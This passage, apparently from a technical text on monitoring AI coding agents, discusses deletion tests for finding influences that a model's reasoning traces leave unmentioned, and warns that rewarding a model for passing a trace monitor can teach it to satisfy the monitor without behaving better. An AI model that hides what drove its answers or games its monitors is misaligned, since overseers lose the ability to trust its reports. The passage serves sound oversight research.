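A developer can check sums and test results in every trace, but running the model 200 times for each one is impractical. Deletion tests are better suited to occasional studies of how a type of influence affects a model. If they showed that notes from colleagues often determine a model's answers but that its traces rarely mention this influence, monitors would have reason not to treat the lack of any mention of such a note as evidence that the model ignored it.

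Rewarding a model for passing any check could undermine that check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises keeping a trace monitor's verdict out of the reward, because the model could learn to satisfy the monitor without behaving any better. The same pressure can arise without training, for example if a team keeps choosing the prompts that produce the fewest flags.
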